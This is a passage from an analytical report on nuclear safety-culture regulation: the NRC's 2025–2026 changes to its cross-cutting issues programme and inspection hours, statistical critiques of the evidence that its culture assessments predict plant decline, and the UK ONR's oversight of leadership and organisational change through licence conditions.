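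The NRC staff paper *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (SECY-25-0045, 2025) shows that the new rules rarely produced themes or issues. In about ten years, plants crossed the threshold for a theme 18 times, 12 of them at the level of a whole area. The NRC opened two issues, one about the safety-conscious work environment and a recent one about human performance. When staff applied the old threshold of four to the same findings, they counted 89 themes. Half of these lasted only one assessment, and only two companies had the same theme for more than two assessments in a row.

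The staff concluded that companies were correcting their problems without the NRC having to open an issue. Some surely were, but many of the short-lived themes could have been due to chance. A plant that happens to have four similar findings one year will often have fewer the next, even if its managers do nothing. The figures show only how long each theme lasted, not what the company did about it, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

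### The case against tags

In October 2024, the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), recommended that the NRC examine what its routine inspections achieved, remove duplicated requirements and reconsider how resident inspectors spend their time. NRC staff found that nearly all of NEI's suggestions matched what they had heard from their own colleagues. NEI's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) claims that the association had been calling for significant reform of the agency for over a decade.

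Critics of the cross-cutting programme made three main complaints, which NRC staff set out in their 2025 paper. One was that tagging is subjective, because an analysis of an event often identifies several weaknesses and an inspector could reasonably choose any of several aspects. The choice matters more as a plant approaches the threshold for a theme, and inspectors and companies then spend more time on it. The complaint fairly describes Harbour Point, the invented plant where a different tag on one finding would have kept the company below the threshold.

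Another complaint was that the programme spends effort on unimportant matters, since most tagged findings are Green. That misses the programme's purpose, which was to see whether minor failings had a common cause before they led to a serious one. The complaint became stronger after 2015, because inspectors still tagged most findings but the higher thresholds meant that tagging almost never led to an issue. Some inspectors called the programme ineffective for this reason.

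Some outside parties the NRC consulted wanted to abolish the programme because companies already monitor their own culture. NRC staff replied that it was the only part of the Reactor Oversight Process that tracked information about safety culture. Without it, they thought, companies might examine their own patterns less rigorously. They also pointed out that cross-cutting problems had often been the root cause of serious decline, and that the agency's own review had found that plants with themes were more likely to get worse.

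### Congress and the White House

NRC staff had tried to revise reactor oversight before. In June 2019 they sent the commissioners a set of recommendations, SECY-19-0067, but later withdrew them. In 2022 they proposed that a team inspection of how plants identify and fix problems take place every three years instead of every two. The commissioners rejected the proposal the following March.

Congress gave the subject new momentum in 2024 with the ADVANCE Act, a law meant to speed up the deployment of nuclear technology. Section 507 required the NRC to report within a year on how it could make oversight and inspection more efficient. The agency had to assess "the cross-cutting issues program", along with travel, inspection planning and document collection. The law did not direct the NRC to weaken or end the programme, and it required the agency to seek the views of non-governmental organizations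 and the public as well as the industry.

In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 went further and directed the NRC to revise the Reactor Oversight Process "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The NRC's report to Congress, *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), counts more than 40 recommendations from the industry and says the agency was acting on many of them.

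The staff's paper of June 2025 offered the commissioners three options for the cross-cutting programme: leave it unchanged, end it, or drop the 23 aspects and sort findings only into the three areas. Staff recommended dropping the aspects. They had also considered using the ten traits in the common language agreed with industry, but thought choosing among ten would take about as much effort as choosing among 23.

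Using three areas should reduce arguments, because an inspector no longer has to decide which of 14 aspects of human performance best fits a skipped step. The staff acknowledged that a company also learns less about where to look. They argued that area-level themes were the better sign of cultural trouble because plants had reached them twice as often. But that frequency depends on the threshold for a theme, and the staff offered no evidence that area-level themes had correctly indicated trouble more often.

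### The vote on the programme

The commissioners voted on the change to the cross-cutting programme between September and December 2025. Three of the five approved it, and the NRC issued their decision in January 2026.

In *SECY-25-0045*, Wright (2025), then chairman, opposed the simplified version because he thought it would still be "too subjective". He did not want to lose the programme's information about culture, and asked the staff to look for objective ways to evaluate culture. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, Crowell also opposed the simplified version, but was more satisfied with what the NRC already had. He valued the programme as an early sign of decline, and wanted staff to work out the right thresholds before simplifying anything.

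Commissioner Marzano voted for the change as a step towards greater objectivity, but asked the staff to reconsider the thresholds (*Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*). Commissioner Weaver also approved it, according to the NRC voting record.

The remaining vote came from Ho Nieh, who had become chairman by the time of the decision. In *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (Nieh, 2025), he argued that parts of the programme duplicated one another and that its effect on safety did not justify the effort it took. In his view, the NRC learned enough about culture from its resident inspectors, its policy statement, the extra inspections at plants with poor ratings, and industry bodies that monitor culture more closely. He warned against Wright's search for objective measures because the agency had few experts in behavioural science, and he wrote that "there is no need for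 such effort" without any sign of safety culture problems.

Nieh was right about the shortage of expertise, but his other arguments are less convincing. The policy statement sets out what the NRC expects of companies but gives the agency no information about them. The extra inspections begin only after a plant's ratings slip, so until then the NRC relies on resident inspectors and the industry to notice problems. Resident inspectors at Davis-Besse saw most of the warning signs and misread them, although inspectors have since gained better procedures for spotting trends. If the NRC waits for signs of trouble before looking for better ways to detect it, the agency is relying on its existing methods to reveal their own failures.

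The commissioners told staff to re-evaluate the thresholds for a theme or propose another objective way of identifying one, but they did not order the study Wright wanted.

### White findings and the NRC's own look at culture

The same decision changed how a plant reaches Column 3, where inspectors must decide for themselves whether culture contributed to its problems. Before 2015, two White results in the same cornerstone were enough. By 2025 it took three White results within one performance area, a broader category that can include several cornerstones. The commissioners have now decided that a plant can stay in Column 2 with any number of White results, and that only a Yellow result will move it to Column 3.

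The staff argued that each White result has only low to moderate significance, so several of them should not trigger a heavier response. They noted that no plant had entered Column 3 through accumulated White results since 2015. Crowell saw this as a sign that the rule might be working as intended. The record is consistent with either reading. But if no plant was triggering the rule, removing it saved the NRC very little inspection work.

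Marzano also voted against this change, which passed three to two like the earlier one. He called it premature because the commissioners were changing what counts as a White result at the same time. A White finding no longer affects a company's column if the company discovers the problem itself. NRC staff estimated that about 20% of White findings over the previous decade would have qualified. This gives companies a reason to look for their own problems, which a good safety culture should encourage. It also leaves fewer White results to add up, so Marzano thought the existing threshold might have turned out to be about right.

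Nieh defended the change by saying that the Reactor Oversight Process "was not designed to be a predictive program". He trusted resident inspectors to notice a decline and tell the company's managers.

The NRC staff conceded that plants affected by the change would not get the independent decision about safety culture that Column 3 requires. They suggested that inspectors could use IP 93100 instead, but that procedure examines whether workers feel free to raise concerns. Inspectors using it could miss a problem like the one at Harbour Point, where workers reported a faulty generator twice and the company did nothing.

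Pilgrim first reached Column 3 because of two White indicators, and NRC assessors eventually found cultural weaknesses there that the company had missed. Under the 2026 rules, the same two indicators would have left the plant in Column 2. The NRC could still have inspected it more closely, but only if the agency's senior staff official approved a departure from the Action Matrix.

### The manual of May 2026

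The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), Inspection Manual Chapter (IMC) 0305, puts these decisions into practice. The table compares the rules for human performance and for problem identification and resolution, and the route to Column 3.

| | Before 2015 | By 2025 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in a year that make a theme | 4 with the same aspect | 6 with the same aspect, or 20 in human performance, or 12 in problem identification and resolution | 20 in human performance, or 12 in problem identification and resolution |
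| When an issue can open | First assessment with a theme | Third in a row | Third in a row |
| White results that lead to Column 3 | 2 in one cornerstone | 3 in one performance area | No number is enough |

The thresholds of 20 and 12 were originally a fallback for plants with many findings of different kinds. Dropping the aspects also removed the lower threshold of six, which left 20 and 12 as the only test. Harbour Point, with eight tagged findings in its bad year, had a theme under the old rules but would fall well short of one today. The commissioners told staff in January to reconsider the thresholds, but the May manual kept the old numbers.

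The NRC can ask the company for a culture assessment if an open issue appears in a second consecutive letter. For a plant whose findings began in January, the request could come about two and a half years later, which is six months later than under the old rules. The NRC would normally ask for an "independent" assessment, which the manual allows staff from another of the company's plants to do. Only a "third-party" assessment has to be done by people from outside the company. NRC inspectors then check whether the company is dealing with the weaknesses the assessment found. If the issue persists after that, senior NRC officials can take it to the company's board of directors.

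The NRC still needs only a chilling effect letter, or one finding that affects more than one person, to identify a theme in the work environment. But it normally waits for the fourth consecutive assessment before opening an issue, reasoning that fear of speaking up takes time to correct.

### Fewer hours and fewer findings

In February 2026, the NRC also proposed cutting the inspections that produce findings. Its *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* would reduce routine inspection at a typical site by 38%, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours a year.

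Staff justified this by the industry's record. Since 2000, the yearly number of accident precursors (events or equipment failures that could have been steps towards a serious accident) had fallen by about 60%. Emergency reactor shutdowns had roughly halved, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024. The average yearly number of findings worse than Green was about 70% lower after 2015 than before, partly because the NRC had changed its thresholds for security. Required inspection hours had fallen by only 7% over the same period. These are real improvements, and a regulator has good reason to spend less time on plants that perform better. But they happened under the heavier inspection programme, so they can't show how plants will perform under a lighter one. Staff warned that the NRC might be slower to notice the early causes of a decline.

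The staff wanted to end the team inspection, held every two years, of how each plant identifies and fixes its problems. They noted that these teams had made none of the 12 White findings recorded under the procedure in ten years. In March the commissioners kept the inspection but made it smaller and extended the interval to three years, an extension they had rejected in 2023. Obadina and Siwy explain in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* that the team shrank from four people to two, and its scope from four areas to one, the company's corrective action programme. Obstacles to the free flow of information are now an optional topic for a separate annual review.

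The commissioners also cut engineering inspections by more than staff had proposed. Together, the two decisions would reduce the total to about 1,160 hours, 42% below the old level, based on figures from Obadina and Siwy.

One of the smaller cuts is to the review of how plants control boric acid corrosion, the problem that started the NRC's work on culture. Inspectors will still do the review, but staff recommended fewer hours for it, citing inspectors' survey answers and the industry's performance.

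The commissioners also approved a higher threshold for recording a finding, which may affect the cross-cutting programme more than the lost hours do. An inspector now generally needs to show that a failing had an actual impact. An error that reduces a safety margin but leaves the equipment able to work counts as minor, so the company still has to correct it but the NRC won't normally record it as a finding. At Harbour Point, the closed valve would still be a finding because the pump could not deliver water. The scaffolding that contractors put up without a review probably would not, unless it had disabled something.

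NRC staff acknowledged that fewer Green findings could affect cross-cutting issues. With the thresholds still at 20 and 12, a plant needs as many findings as before to reach a theme, but inspectors now have less time to look, and they record fewer of the failings they see. The head of the NRC's Midwestern region, which includes Davis-Besse, declined to concur with the paper. The NRC also received a formal objection to the new bar, which it has not published.

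The commissioners did ask for checks on the effects of the changes. Staff plan to review by December 2028 whether the changes have worked, and a broader assessment will consider the combined effect of these and the other regulatory changes under way. The NRC can also restore inspections if it observes "a significant decline in safety performance".

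## Whether safety culture assessments predict safety performance

The NRC reviewed in 2014 and 2023 whether its inspectors' judgements about culture predicted declines in safety performance, and the results differed. When the commissioners voted on the cross-cutting programme in late 2025, they disagreed about how informative it was.

An assessment method is reliable if two assessors of the same plant would reach the same judgement, and valid if that judgement reflects how safe the plant is. A reliable method isn't necessarily valid. Assessors could agree on how many safety posters hang in a plant, for example, but the number might have nothing to do with the risk of an accident. Validity does require some reliability, though, because a rating that depends mostly on who gave it can't predict much about the plant.

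### Whether assessors agree

The NRC could test whether its inspectors agree by having two of them independently tag the same descriptions of failings and comparing the results. Neither review reports such a test. In the 2023 review, McKenna relied instead on the share of findings that inspectors tagged, which was steady at about 80% a year. That share dipped noticeably in 2013, when the NRC reworded many of the aspects, so the available tags probably affect what inspectors record.

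Inspectors can also agree by luck. If two of them each tagged a random 80% of findings, they would agree on whether to tag 68% of the time. Since May 2026, inspectors have chosen from three broad areas instead of 23 aspects. NRC staff expected this to reduce subjectivity, and inspectors will surely agree more often, but some of the added agreement could be luck. Averages for 2009 to 2013 in the NRC's *Working Group Recommendations to Revise the Substantive Cross-Cutting Issue Process* (2014) imply that about 69% of tags were for human performance and nearly all the rest for problem identification and resolution. Two inspectors who picked areas at random in those proportions would agree 57% of the time.

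Reviewers on the IAEA's SCART missions each gave separate ratings, which would show how much trained assessors differ, but the teams included neither the ratings nor their medians in their reports.

### The 2014 review

The 2014 review looked at open cross-cutting issues, the formal concerns the NRC raised when similar findings accumulated and it doubted the company's response. Power companies had told the agency in November 2013 that these issues were their top concern about how it assessed plants. They disputed that four similar findings, mostly of very low safety significance, pointed to a performance problem.

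NRC staff found no correlation between whether a plant had an open issue and its performance in the Action Matrix. Plants without an open issue had moved to a worse column 86 times. In ten of those cases, the NRC had identified a theme but had not opened an issue. Staff concluded that open issues were not a leading indicator of decline, and that the process used a lot of resources with no apparent safety benefit to match.

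The 86 cases show that the NRC often failed to raise an issue before a plant declined. They don't show how often plants with an open issue went on to decline, which a regulator would need to know before acting on an open issue. A successful warning would also look like a false alarm in these statistics, because the company would have fixed its problems and the plant would not have declined. Staff recognized this difficulty and said they could not call the process effective or ineffective.

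The NRC working group that followed up the review hoped that higher thresholds would predict decline better, but it chose them based on how rarely plants reached them. Only about 3% of sites had at least 20 findings in human performance in a given year, or at least 12 in problem identification and resolution. The group's two lists of plants that would have crossed its proposed thresholds between 2009 and 2013 include Palo Verde, Browns Ferry and Fort Calhoun, which all reached Column 4 before the period ended. Pilgrim and Arkansas Nuclear One, which reached Column 4 in 2015, are on neither list.

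### The 2023 review

McKenna's team counted tags instead of open issues. For plants in Column 1, where all results are Green, it checked whether tags and other signs of weak culture in one year predicted any of three outcomes in the next: a move to a worse column, an accident precursor, or a reactive inspection, which the NRC carries out after an event. Several of the signs predicted at least one outcome. Plants with an unusually high count of such a sign were about twice as likely to experience the outcome it predicted.

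Tags were most strongly linked to plants moving to a worse column. Of Column 1 plants with 14 or more human performance tags in a year, 42.4% needed more oversight the following year, compared with 17.5% of the rest. Of those with six or more problem identification and resolution tags, 43.2% needed more oversight, compared with 17.0% of the rest.

The team chose these cut-offs to pick out roughly the worst tenth of plants. For 100 Column 1 plants, the human performance figures work out as follows:

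| | 14 or more tags | Fewer than 14 tags | All plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed more oversight the next year | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Stayed in Column 1 | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A regulator who picked ten plants at random would expect to include two of the 20 that were about to decline. Picking the ten with the most tags would raise that to four, but it would miss the other 16, and the remaining six plants picked would stay in Column 1. Tags for problem identification and resolution predict decline about equally well.

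The declines were also mostly modest. Because 99% of the results that feed into a plant's rating are Green, the team treated any worse result as significant. A single White result was enough to move a plant out of Column 1. The figures are therefore weak evidence about whether tags predict anything as serious as the cavity at Davis-Besse.

### Whether the tags add anything

Inspectors tagged about 80% of Green findings, so a plant with many tags usually has many findings. The tags might therefore predict trouble only because they reflect the number of findings, and the inspector's opinion of the cause might add nothing. The NRC could check this by comparing plants that had the same number of findings but different numbers of human performance tags. McKenna does not report such a comparison or any other control for the number of findings.

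The number of Green findings fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020, largely because the NRC changed how it screened them, and serious findings also became much rarer after 2015. If the team used the same cut-off of 14 in every year, as its charts suggest, most of the plants above the cut-off came from the earlier years, when plants were more likely to get a White result anyway.

As an invented example, suppose 30% of plants declined each year in the early period and 10% in the later one, regardless of their tags. If nine of 50 early plants and one of 50 later plants had 14 or more tags, about 28% of those ten plants would decline, compared with 19% of the others. The gap would be nine percentage points, even though tags would not predict decline within either period. The real gap was 25 points, so the difference between periods probably explains only part of it.

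NRC inspectors supply both the tags and many of the results that move a plant to a worse column. If a regional office distrusts a company and looks harder, it will probably find more failings of every kind. McKenna found that tags predicted moves in the Action Matrix better than they predicted risky events in general, and took this as a sign that tags reflect how well people run the plant. But one would also expect this result if the same inspectors influenced both the tags and the moves. McKenna suggests that knowing about a plant's cultural weaknesses may similarly influence the NRC's decision to send a team for a reactive inspection.

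Only three tags in 15 years concerned fear of speaking up, which is far too few to test statistically whether tags detect it.

Evidence from individual plants is mixed. Inspection reports described concerns about culture as early as 2016 at a plant that McKenna does not name, evidently Grand Gulf in Mississippi. The plant then had three White results in the same cornerstone within four years, followed by a Yellow in 2020. It was also on the working group's list of plants with many tags between 2009 and 2013. Point Beach in Wisconsin was also on the group's lists, but McKenna reports that it showed no significant cultural weakness when it was in Column 3 in 2013, and it has not gone beyond Column 2 since.

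### What the Column 4 record shows

McKenna is most confident about the culture assessments that the NRC carries out at plants in Column 4, and rates them "highly effective". The main evidence is that none of the five plants assessed since 2006 has returned to Column 3 or 4.

Every plant in Column 4 gets a culture assessment, so nobody knows how many would have relapsed without one. Even if each plant had a one-in-four chance of relapsing, all five would avoid it about 24% of the time. Two of the five also had little time to relapse, since Fort Calhoun closed in 2016 and Pilgrim in 2019.

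The assessments were also part of a much larger effort by the NRC and the companies, so it is hard to say which part helped. A plant in Column 4 is at its worst and is likely to improve somewhat anyway. The assessors found weaknesses that companies had missed, as at Pilgrim, but finding out why a plant has failed is easier than predicting which apparently sound plant will fail next.

### A survey of workers at 63 sites

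*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) is the best test that does not start with inspectors' findings. Two of the researchers worked for the NRC and the third for INPO, the industry body that owned the data. In the summer of 2010 they invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site to take a survey. The response rate was 48%, which yielded 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, an average of 46 per site.

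Respondents rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a seven-point scale. The researchers averaged the answers for each site and compared them with measures of performance in 2010 and 2011. In the table, a correlation of 0 means no relationship, and a negative correlation means that sites with better scores tended to have fewer problems, with −1 the strongest possible. An asterisk marks results the researchers considered statistically significant.

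| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| All cross-cutting tags | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Tags in problem identification and resolution | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Open cross-cutting issues | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Action Matrix column | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
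| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Injuries at work | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Almost all the correlations are in the same direction, and far more of them are statistically significant than would be expected by chance. Some of the performance measures, such as unplanned shutdowns, also depend little on an inspector's opinion. The survey therefore measured something related to how well plants ran.

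But the connection is weak. A correlation of −0.30 means that survey scores account for about 9% of the variation in the next year's Action Matrix column. The researchers also entered the survey's nine themes, such as management commitment and questioning attitude, into a single calculation, and together these accounted for 23% to 52% of the variation in most of the 2010 measures. With only 63 sites, though, nine sets of random numbers would account for about 15% on average. After the standard adjustment for this, the range falls to between 10% and 43%, and the figure for the Action Matrix column in 2011 falls to zero.

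Another problem is that survey answers may reflect past trouble. Staff at a plant that has just had several unplanned shutdowns may think less of its culture, and plants in trouble one year are often still in trouble the next. The researchers did not control for performance in 2010 when they compared the survey with performance in 2011, so the study doesn't show whether a regulator who already knew a plant's record would have learned anything new from the survey. McKenna's review is less exposed to this problem because it started with plants that all had Green results.

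Morrow and colleagues surveyed each site only once, and they say that one survey cannot establish cause and effect. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019), who carry out culture evaluations, nevertheless cite the study among their evidence that safety performance improves as culture does. The study could not have shown this, because the researchers did not measure changes in culture.

Judging from the survey's figures, only about 6% of the variation in individual answers was between sites, and the rest was among people at the same site. An average of 46 answers was still reliable enough to compare sites, but an assessor who interviewed five or six people could easily get the wrong impression.

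### What the academic critics dispute

Some researchers doubt that better statistics would help. Frank Guldenmund, a safety scientist at Delft University of Technology, argued in *The use of questionnaires in safety culture research* (2007) that questionnaires had not been very successful at exposing the core of an organization's culture. This resembles Schein's objection that questionnaires miss most of what people take for granted. Both objections are good reasons not to call a survey score a measurement of culture, but a score could still be a useful warning even if it doesn't reveal people's basic assumptions.

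The sociologist Susan Silbey made a more political criticism in *Taming Prometheus* (2009). She argued that talk of safety culture often reduces it to the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, usually those with the least authority, and neglects conflicts of interest and differences in power. The nuclear survey supports her argument on one point. Almost all respondents agreed with statements about their own responsibility for safety (the average score was 6.5 out of 7), but these answers had little connection with plant performance. Answers about management's commitment to safety were much more closely connected with performance; their correlation with tags in the same year was −0.44.

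Defenders of assessment can reply that a competent assessor does examine the people in charge. At Pilgrim, the NRC's inspection led the company to trace part of its decline to the corporate level. The reply is weaker for tags, because inspectors can usually see what a technician did but not the budget decision behind it.

The psychologist Gudela Grote and her colleague Johann Weichbrodt gave their view in the title of a 2013 chapter, *Why Regulators Should Stay Away from Safety Culture and Stick to Rules Instead*. Inspectors can judge compliance with rules more reliably than they can judge safety culture, but they still have to recognize which problems deserve a closer look under the rules. At Davis-Besse, they mistook most of the warning signs for a nuisance.

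Morrow and colleagues concede to critics that nobody has established a threshold that separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one, and that organizations with quite different cultures may be equally safe. A regulator would therefore find it hard to defend a penalty based on a score.

### Using a weak predictor

A weak predictor can still help a regulator decide which plants to assess. McKenna's team suggested that the NRC consider assessing culture at every plant every two or three years, and estimated that each assessment would take 60 to 80 inspection hours. At 70 hours each, assessing 100 Column 1 plants would take 7,000 hours and reach all 20 that were about to decline, or 350 hours for each declining plant reached. Assessing only the ten with the most human performance tags would take 700 hours and reach four of the 20, or 175 hours for each. Using the tags would therefore halve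 the hours needed to reach a declining plant, but would miss 16 of the 20. These figures do not measure whether an assessment would prevent a decline.

Predictions like these will be harder to test in future. According to the 2025 NRC staff paper, only two plants had moved to Column 3 since 2016, and the industry had 84 findings worse than Green in the ten years to 2024. Serious declines are now so rare that researchers would need many years of data to tell whether a warning sign is useful. Because of the 2026 changes to findings, tags and columns, new figures will also not be comparable with McKenna's. But the NRC could still use its records from 2007 to 2021 to check whether tags predicted anything after controlling for the year and the number of findings.

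## How the UK regulator oversees leadership, management and culture at nuclear sites

British regulators can act on how a nuclear company organizes and staffs itself because its site licence covers both. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every licence. Most set goals and let the company decide how to meet them, as ONR's *LC 6* (2025) explains. For example, a licensee must make adequate arrangements for training, and inspectors judge whether those arrangements are adequate and whether staff follow them. Breaking a condition is a criminal offence. Under *Nuclear site licences* (1996), part of the Nuclear Installations Act, both the company and the individuals on the site responsible for the breach could be guilty.

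None of the licence conditions requires a good safety culture. ONR's *Safety culture assessment and improvement* (2025) acknowledges that Parliament has not prescribed safety culture in law. ONR relies instead on conditions about things that shape or reveal culture, such as management systems, supervision, incident investigation and staffing.

A company must show that it is capable before it gets a licence, and ONR assesses its organization as well as its design and site. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) advises that a company building a new plant should have used its system for controlling reorganizations for about 12 months before the licensing decision. ONR accepts that such a company will grow quickly and may not get its organization right the first time.

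### Dounreay and British Energy

The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), ONR's predecessor within the Health and Safety Executive, turned its attention to management in the late 1990s, when nuclear companies were replacing their own staff with contractors.

In May 1998 a digger cut a power cable at Dounreay, a nuclear research and reprocessing site in the north of Scotland, and part of the site lost power for 16 hours. NII and the Scottish environmental regulator responded with an audit of how the operator, the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), managed safety. *Hazard alert at Dounreay in new safety scare* (Arthur, 1998) reported that an NII inspector had noted an "us and them" attitude between contractors and management the year before the power cut.

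The auditors concluded that UKAEA depended too heavily on contractors. The Irish Times' *'Chronic problems' at nuclear plant* reported that they also suspected it had been running plants "without clear knowledge of some of the risks". Dounreay had lost experienced workers through reorganization, which had also made responsibility for safety less clear, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The chief inspector still considered the site "currently safe", according to The Independent.

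The regulators made 143 recommendations and gave UKAEA until 30 November to say how it would respond. They would also decide when the site could resume operations (Business Insurance, 1998). UKAEA accepted that it needed a "culture change". Two years later it had fully dealt with only nine recommendations, though Nuclear Engineering International said 51 more, mainly about management and safety culture, should progress soon. By the regulators' final report, UKAEA had fully dealt with 89, and many of the rest concerned waste and decommissioning work that would take decades. NII could evidently get a company to change its management. It is harder to say whether attitudes changed too, since a company can complete a recommendation without its staff thinking any differently.

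NII's next big audit, in 1999, was of British Energy, which ran eight nuclear power stations through two subsidiaries. The audit did not follow an accident, but the company had been cutting staff since its privatization in 1996. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an American campaign group, included the audit report in its *Petition to Intervene in License Transfer Proceeding* (2000). It wanted the NRC to consider the report before letting a company half-owned by British Energy take over a reactor in New Jersey.

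In 1997 and early 1998, NII had inspected British Energy's procedures for managing the cuts and found them generally acceptable. It then noticed poor safety reviews, late modifications and weak technical advice often enough to suspect a common cause. The auditors interviewed more than 250 people at the two subsidiaries and their main contractors. Staff at all levels were committed to safety, and the auditors heard that managers had delayed some profitable work so that safety projects could be finished.

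But the company had cut jobs because it expected less work, and the work at the larger subsidiary had not decreased. The company used contractors to fill the gap, including some people it had recently let go. Several key areas had only one expert left. Some staff worked long overtime and did not report all of it. The procedures had required managers to provide a trained replacement before someone left, but managers had weakened this to a promise to provide training. They had also approved some departures after the person had left.

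Although NII saw no immediate danger at the power stations, it told British Energy to stop cutting staff until the company could show that its forecasts of future work were reliable and that its change procedures would protect safety. The NRC would have struggled to justify a similar step after its 1998 decision on assessing management.

The audit also shows the risk of relying on what people say they value. British Energy's staff did care about safety, so a survey might well have produced good scores, but the company was losing the people it needed to act on that concern. NII had missed much of this in its earlier inspections, when it concentrated on the procedures for managing cuts. In 1999 it examined the effects of the cuts. It published the report in January 2000, with 103 recommendations by Nuclear Engineering International's count. By then, NII had added a thirty-sixth condition to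 the standard licence, on organizational change.

### False data and a long leak at Sellafield

Sellafield, in north-west England, is Britain's largest nuclear site. In 1999 it emerged that workers at a small fuel plant there had copied old measurements of fuel pellets into their records instead of taking new ones. Some of the fuel had already gone to Japan. NII reported in February 2000 that the fuel was safe to use, because a machine had measured every pellet and the workers' measurements were an additional check. It blamed the workers for falsifying the data and managers for poor supervision. In a separate inspection of the whole site, NII found wider weaknesses in safety management. It demanded a plan to correct them and would not let the fuel plant restart until the owner, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), had dealt with NII's recommendations. BNFL's chief executive resigned that month.

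Five years later, BNFL discovered that about 83 cubic metres of highly radioactive liquid had escaped from a broken pipe at THORP, a reprocessing plant on the same site. The liquid stayed inside a sealed concrete cell and hurt nobody, but it had been leaking for months, and staff had not followed up signs of the leak from their instruments. Investigators found that operators had grown used to working with alarms sounding, and that people assumed a fairly modern plant would not leak. Staff at Davis-Besse had similarly come to treat warning signs as a nuisance.

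NII required BNFL to improve the plant and the way it was run, and to get consent before restarting THORP. BNFL pleaded guilty to breaking three licence conditions, on operating instructions, safety equipment and leaks, and a court fined it £500,000 in 2006. Culture helped to explain the leak, but the prosecution depended on those breaches. The leak also shows the limits of NII's intervention in 2000, because improvements to safety management across the site had not stopped one plant's staff from ignoring alarms.

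### Controlling a reorganization

NII added Licence Condition 36 after auditing British Energy. It requires a licensee to have enough money and people to run the site safely, and to control any change to its structure or resources that might affect safety. The licensee must grade each change by its importance and justify it in writing before making it. ONR can order the licensee to halt a change.

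Most licensees use four categories. The examples below are ONR's.

| Category | Possible effect if the change goes wrong | Example | ONR's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major reduction in nuclear safety | Selling the site, or outsourcing a safety function on a large scale | Must agree before the change |
| 2 | Significant reduction | Cutting a safety team substantially | Gets at least 20 working days' notice and can call the change in |
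| 3 | Minor reduction | Cutting a team slightly | Samples the licensee's register |
| 4 | Little or none | Moving staff when a project ends | Samples the licensee's register |

Suppose Saltmarsh, an invented site, wants to save money by cutting the team that reviews its safety cases from ten people to six. The managers first grade the proposal. They must assume the cut will be badly planned or carried out, and they cannot count the safeguards they intend to add. On that basis, losing four of ten reviewers is a Category 2 change.

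They then compare the smaller team with the site's "nuclear baseline", a record of the posts and skills it needs to stay safe. The managers should also consult the reviewers, who know which tasks take longest, though this may be awkward. The baseline shows that two of the four people leaving are the only ones who can check a certain type of calculation. Saltmarsh decides that it must train two engineers from another department before the reviewers leave. It also chooses early signs of trouble to watch for, such as overtime and a growing backlog of reviews.

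A senior manager who understands the implications endorses the proposal, taking advice from the site's nuclear safety committee if necessary. Saltmarsh then sends it to ONR at least 20 working days before the first reviewer is due to leave. If the plan involves redundancies, ONR expects to hear about it before the company starts its formal consultation with staff.

ONR can let the cut go ahead or make Saltmarsh wait for its agreement. An inspector might ask whether six people can do the work of ten, and who will judge whether the two engineers are ready. After the cut, the board should track overtime and the backlog, and have someone review whether the change worked. If the reviewers leave before the engineers have finished their training, Saltmarsh is repeating British Energy's mistake, and ONR could order it to stop.

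The company could try to avoid this by losing two people in March and two in September, and classing each loss as a separate Category 3 change. ONR calls this "salami slicing" and tells inspectors to look for it in the register of changes. Inspectors also check whether a long series of genuine small changes has weakened the organization.

ONR's power to call in a Category 2 change comes from the licensee's own arrangements, and ONR concedes that such "derived" powers have "no formal legal basis". But its power to halt a change is in the licence itself. ONR expects to use that power rarely, but it gives a company a good reason to cooperate before it is needed.

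The Condition 36 procedure is more likely to pick up decisions than gradual changes in attitude. Replacing one post-holder with another may not trigger it, even though a new head of safety who never challenges anyone could do more damage than the loss of four reviewers. ONR deals with individual competence under another condition and tells inspectors to pay attention to changes on the board, but a competent successor who is more deferential could still go unnoticed.

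### What inspectors look for

ONR's *Methodology for undertaking Leadership and Management for Safety (LMfS) reviews* (2024) sets out four of ONR's safety assessment principles, which describe what it expects of a company's leaders. Leaders should focus the organization on high standards of safety (MS.1), and the organization should be capable of keeping its activities safe (MS.2). Decisions that affect safety should be "informed, rational, objective, transparent and prudent" (MS.3). The company should also learn from experience, both its own and that of others (MS.4). The principles are criteria for inspectors, not separate legal duties.

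The Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR) expectations apply to the board as well as to frontline workers. ONR wants directors to receive good information about safety and to question it, and it wants reward systems to discourage complacency. By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2006 scheme left accountability and safety policies out of routine inspections.

Inspectors who are not specialists in culture gather much of the evidence during ordinary visits. ONR's *Safety Culture Guide for Inspectors* (2019) gives them questions such as "When did you last stop a job for safety reasons?" and a follow-up about what happened as a result. A worker who can't recall stopping a job may have had no reason to, so ONR warns against treating one observation as typical. Inspectors report anything significant to specialists in leadership and management, who may look for a wider pattern, ask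 the company what it has noticed, or arrange a targeted inspection.

For inspections under Condition 36, ONR's *LC 36* recommends interviewing board members, managers and ordinary workers, and asking the company's internal regulator for its opinion. Inspectors should check that people can do their jobs, not only that every post is filled. They don't normally examine a licensee's finances, but they watch for signs of underfunding, such as long-standing vacancies or delayed maintenance. They can also visit corporate headquarters, where managers may have made the decisions that led to a shortage on site.

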